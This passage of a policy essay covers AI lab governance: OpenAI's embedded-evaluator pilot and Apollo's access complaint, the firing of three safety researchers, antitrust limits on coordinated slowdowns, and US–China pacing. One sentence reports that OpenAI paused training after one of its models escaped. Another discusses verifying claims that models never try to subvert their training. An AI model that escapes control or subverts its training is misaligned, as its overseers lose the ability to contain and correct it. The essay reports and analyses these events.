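The right proved useful within three weeks. In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo had said earlier that even the original terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Transluce also said its own access was not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI called Apollo's complaint a mischaracterization, Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*. OpenAI says the pilot gives Apollo access to models,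 training records and monitoring information, plus staff support and computing power.

OpenAI may be describing the types of material Apollo can see, while Meinke is describing how much of OpenAI's work that material covers. Both statements could then be true, but the narrow scope would still be a serious problem. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that inspectors try to verify or disprove a lab's specific claims about safety. Suppose a lab claims that its models never try to subvert their training. Inspectors who saw only one part of one model's training could disprove this by finding a single case there. If they found none, they would have learned little about the rest, so they couldn't verify the claim.

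OpenAI let these groups in although no law required it to. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, credits the company with choosing credible ones. He also points out that OpenAI presented the program as fulfilling the White House Accord, which only calls for outside checks, and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge of September 12. He fears that OpenAI is quietly retreating from that pledge.

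Dave Karpf predicted trouble of this kind in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), published five days after Amodei's first essay. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replied that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it, under threat of heavy fines. An evaluator who is there only at a lab's invitation can see only what the lab allows.

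Karpf also asked who would pay the inspectors. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Karpf thinks an inspector with the same skills who earns a fifth as much will eventually apply for a job there, and that one paid by the lab's own backers is not independent. He compares such inspectors to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in fraud. Apollo's public complaint is evidence that its staff, at least, have not yet become too friendly with OpenAI. But they could only complain, because nobody could order OpenAI to give them more access.

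### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Inspectors also depend on employees who will tell them where to look. On October 9, four weeks after Altman's pledge, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts of the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that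 what OpenAI had said about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety inside the company.

The two accounts could both be partly true, because a researcher can break a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something the evaluator ought to know. The important facts are what the researchers shared and whether OpenAI's rules gave them a permitted way to share it. Whoever is right, other employees may now hesitate to speak to an inspector. California's SB 53 would give them little reassurance, because it does not protect reports to a private evaluator.

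### Why competitors cannot simply agree to slow down

The idea of a joint slowdown is older than Amodei's essays. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposed that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities should pause some of its work and notify the other labs, which would then pause related work. They would resume once adequate precautions were in place. Such a plan would face legal problems in the United States even if every lab wanted it.

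The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts are particularly hostile to agreements to limit output, and an agreement to hold back better models looks a lot like one. A safety motive may not protect the labs. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding competitively because, it said, cheap work would endanger the public. The Court held that the supposed dangers of competition itself were no defense.

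Nine days after Amodei's first essay, AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) described an antitrust suit claiming that the four companies had coordinated to slow AI development, which could harm paying subscribers. The claim may fail, since several executives can like the same essay without agreeing to anything. But the prospect of such suits gives company lawyers a reason to keep executives from discussing the pace of development with rivals at all.

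AI companies therefore asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption. The Trump administration called this "moat-digging", an attempt to protect their position from new competitors (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both more regulation and permission to agree on limits among themselves (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Participants in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a forum held by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, debated whether an exemption is necessary, since existing law may already distinguish genuine, narrow cooperation on safety from collusion.

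The suspicion is reasonable, because a broad exemption would let a few dominant companies meet in private and decide how good everyone's AI should be. But antitrust law is an obstacle only to private agreements. A lab can legally slow down on its own, as Anthropic did, and competitors can lobby together for a law. If Congress orders every lab to wait 90 days, labs that comply are not colluding. A statute would also leave the decision to people who answer to voters. The labs' best argument for an exemption is that Congress may take years to act.

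Even a lawful agreement needs verification. To check a 14-day wait, an inspector has to know when a model finished training and which model researchers used afterward. A lab under pressure might also describe research as safety work when it mostly made the next model more capable. And the inspector has to report quickly, because Fudenberg and Koh found that a safe pace can break down if rivals learn of cheating too late. The leading labs are only weeks or months apart, so an evaluator who publishes after four months might reveal a violation only after it has decided the race.

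Checking a lab in another country is much harder. The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that if AI is as dangerous as Amodei thinks, its governance must extend beyond a coalition of democracies. It recommends a United Nations process on verification, methods borrowed from arms control, and a body with the authority to restrict the most dangerous systems. The United States and China have so far agreed only to a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which could help contain an accident but would not let either country check what the other is training.

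### Whether the leading lab should set the pace

Amodei's case for building frontier AI while warning about it rests on what he calls a "race to the top", in which Anthropic adopts a responsible practice and market pressure leads its competitors to copy it. For example, when candidates join Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect.

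Amodei admits that a company can do more to raise other companies' safety standards when it leads, but that leading also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that this is a bad trade, because competitors copy Anthropic's speed as well as its safety, and even Anthropic's standards are woefully inadequate. He adds that by Amodei's own account, a company can still have this influence from second place. Some safety researchers have broken with Anthropic for similar reasons. On the day its shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters and called for a ban on recursive self-improvement.

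Embedded evaluators are a fair test of whether competition can improve safety. Anthropic committed to them on September 12, Altman promised the same within hours, and OpenAI had four groups under contract nine weeks later. Competitors clearly copy one another. But OpenAI gave Apollo and Transluce less access than Altman had promised, and could still say it had embedded evaluators. Competition on safety works better for practices that outsiders can compare, such as whether a lab admits inspectors, than for details such as how much the inspectors can see.

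The training delay will test the theory further, because other labs would give up more by copying it. OpenAI had already paused training in September after one of its models escaped. But as of early December, no other lab had announced a delay in response to Anthropic's.

Karpf objects mainly to Amodei's role. He grants that Amodei believes what he writes, but says that Anthropic is winning the race and is asking the government to require practices it has already adopted, which would give it an advantage over its rivals. Karpf expects Amodei to revise the proposals whenever they hinder Anthropic, and points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the company's stock market listing.

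This is a good argument against letting Amodei design the rules, but a weaker one against the rules themselves. A common speed limit does tend to keep the labs in their current order, which suits whoever is ahead. But Amodei's law would also exempt small companies, let states be stricter and give an agency the power to forbid Anthropic's own training runs. A company that only wanted protection from competitors would probably ask for less. If Karpf is right about the incentives, the remedy is for legislators to take the useful parts of the plan and set the numbers themselves, which might well mean a longer wait than 90 days.

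### Whether slowing down gives the lead to someone else

Amodei rejects a full pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He says American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. He proposes using part of that lead for safety while tightening chip export controls so that the lead shrinks more slowly.

The AI Futures Project estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, if it applied only to American labs, would delay the automation of white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. With a nine-month lead, the United States would still be at least four months ahead. But if the best Chinese model is only about three months behind, as Raschka calculated for models that anyone can download, a Chinese lab could automate that work first. This is probably too pessimistic, because Chinese developers learn partly from American models and would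 slow down somewhat too.

Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project, thinks Amodei is too hopeful about how much a few months can improve safety. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead, so an agreement with China is probably unavoidable. The project proposes pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating. If China were determined to race anyway, American labs would resume research and go as slowly as they could without losing.

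If American labs paused and negotiations then failed, they would have lost some of their lead over China and gained only the safety research done in the meantime. Amodei's plan risks less if China refuses to cooperate, but it also gives China less reason to agree, since American labs would keep advancing during the talks.
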